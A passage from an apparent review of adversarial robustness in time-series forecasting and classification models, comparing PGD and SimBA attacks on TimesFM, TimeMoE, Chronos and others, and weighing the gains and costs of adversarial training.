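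The untargeted attacks caused more error as either part of the budget grew. The next table gives the relative rise in error on two datasets, averaged over 16 budgets. A value of 1 means the error doubled. SimBA is a gradient-free attack that tries small changes and keeps those that help the attack.

| Model | Weather, PGD | Weather, SimBA | Solar power, PGD | Solar power, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
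| TimesFM | 38.32 | 2.19 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.64 | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 1.25 | Not tested | 1.64 |

TimesFM was among the most accurate models on unaltered data, but PGD raised its error on the solar data to almost 50 times its original level. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, although TimeMoE looks robust under PGD. Zhang and colleagues think the part of TimeMoE that routes inputs to different subnetworks disrupts the gradient. If so, the PGD result is a sign of gradient masking, and the model's true error curve is higher than the one measured with PGD.

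Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert each reading to one of a fixed set of values. A small change usually leaves the converted value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the researchers didn't run PGD on these models. SimBA still raised TabPFN-TS's error by 52 to 250 percent, depending on the dataset. An approximate derivative, the usual remedy for rounded sensor readings, might make a gradient attack possible here too.

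Targeted attacks, which steer the forecast toward a chosen path such as an inverted trend, levelled off as the budget grew. This is partly because the study scores them by the fraction of the original distance to the target that the attack removes. If the distance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score can never exceed 1, whereas untargeted error has no upper limit. At some large budgets the match with the target got worse, which the researchers attribute to oversteering. An attack that kept its best forecast so far and also tried smaller changes could avoid this.

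The effect of input length is less clear. When PGD could alter half the time steps, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the foundation models' error more than sevenfold. But SegRNN's error under attack fell as its input grew from 48 to 120 readings. This is the total error after the attack, so part of the fall may come from better forecasts on unaltered data.

### How adversarial training moves the curve

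Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct output for altered inputs, which should move its accuracy curve to the right. Fink and colleagues fine-tuned CERN's classifier on PGD examples, which they generated during training, and tested 296 windows:

| Largest change, in standard deviations | Ordinary model | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.06 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
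| 0.12 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.24 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Average accuracy over this range, calculated with the trapezoid rule, rose from 73 to 82 percent. If the curves are straight between the measured points, the budget needed to reduce accuracy to 60 percent rose by nearly 30 percent, from about 0.18 to 0.23. The improvement is useful, but the fine-tuned model still misclassifies more than 40 percent of windows at the largest budget.

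Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points after fine-tuning, but this is a single window out of 296, so it shows only that fine-tuning did not visibly reduce clean accuracy. Fink and colleagues suggest that the altered recordings helped by adding variety to a small training set. Outside the main experiment, they also found that fine-tuning an existing model worked better than adversarial training from the start.

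Rathore and colleagues used FGSM examples to retrain a heart-trace classifier whose clean accuracy had been 93.5 percent. At ε = 0.1, its accuracy rose from 73.2 to 92.1 percent on FGSM examples and from 32 to 88 percent on BIM examples. These figures probably make the defence look stronger than it is, because the altered recordings were generated with the original model, whereas an attacker would compute new gradients from the retrained one. On the FaceFour dataset, accuracy on FGSM examples fell from 70.5 to 54.5 percent after retraining. Rathore and colleagues don't report the retrained models' clean accuracy.

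A similar problem may affect Krishan and colleagues' results. After training on BIM examples, the electricity model's error at ε = 0.25 fell from 0.458 to 0.107, while its error on clean data rose by about 5 percent, from 0.076 to 0.080. The disk model's error was 0.013 at every budget from 3 to 11. An attack that used the retrained model's own gradients would normally cause more error as the budget grew, so the constant error suggests that the test reused examples generated before retraining. The disk model's clean error also fell from 0.072 to 0.013, so part of the improvement came from better forecasting in general.

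Rajhans and Khawarey found a clearer trade-off on their security data. They made 20 percent of the training examples adversarial, using FGSM with ε = 0.05. Average accuracy over budgets up to 0.30 rose by 0.08 to 0.12, and clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percent. Their classifier takes fixed lists of features as input, so clean accuracy could fall by a different amount for a sequence model.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers will alter the model's inputs. Suppose adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 10 points. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, the retrained model makes fewer mistakes overall only when 10q > 3(1 − q), so q must exceed about 23 percent. The threshold is lower if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones.
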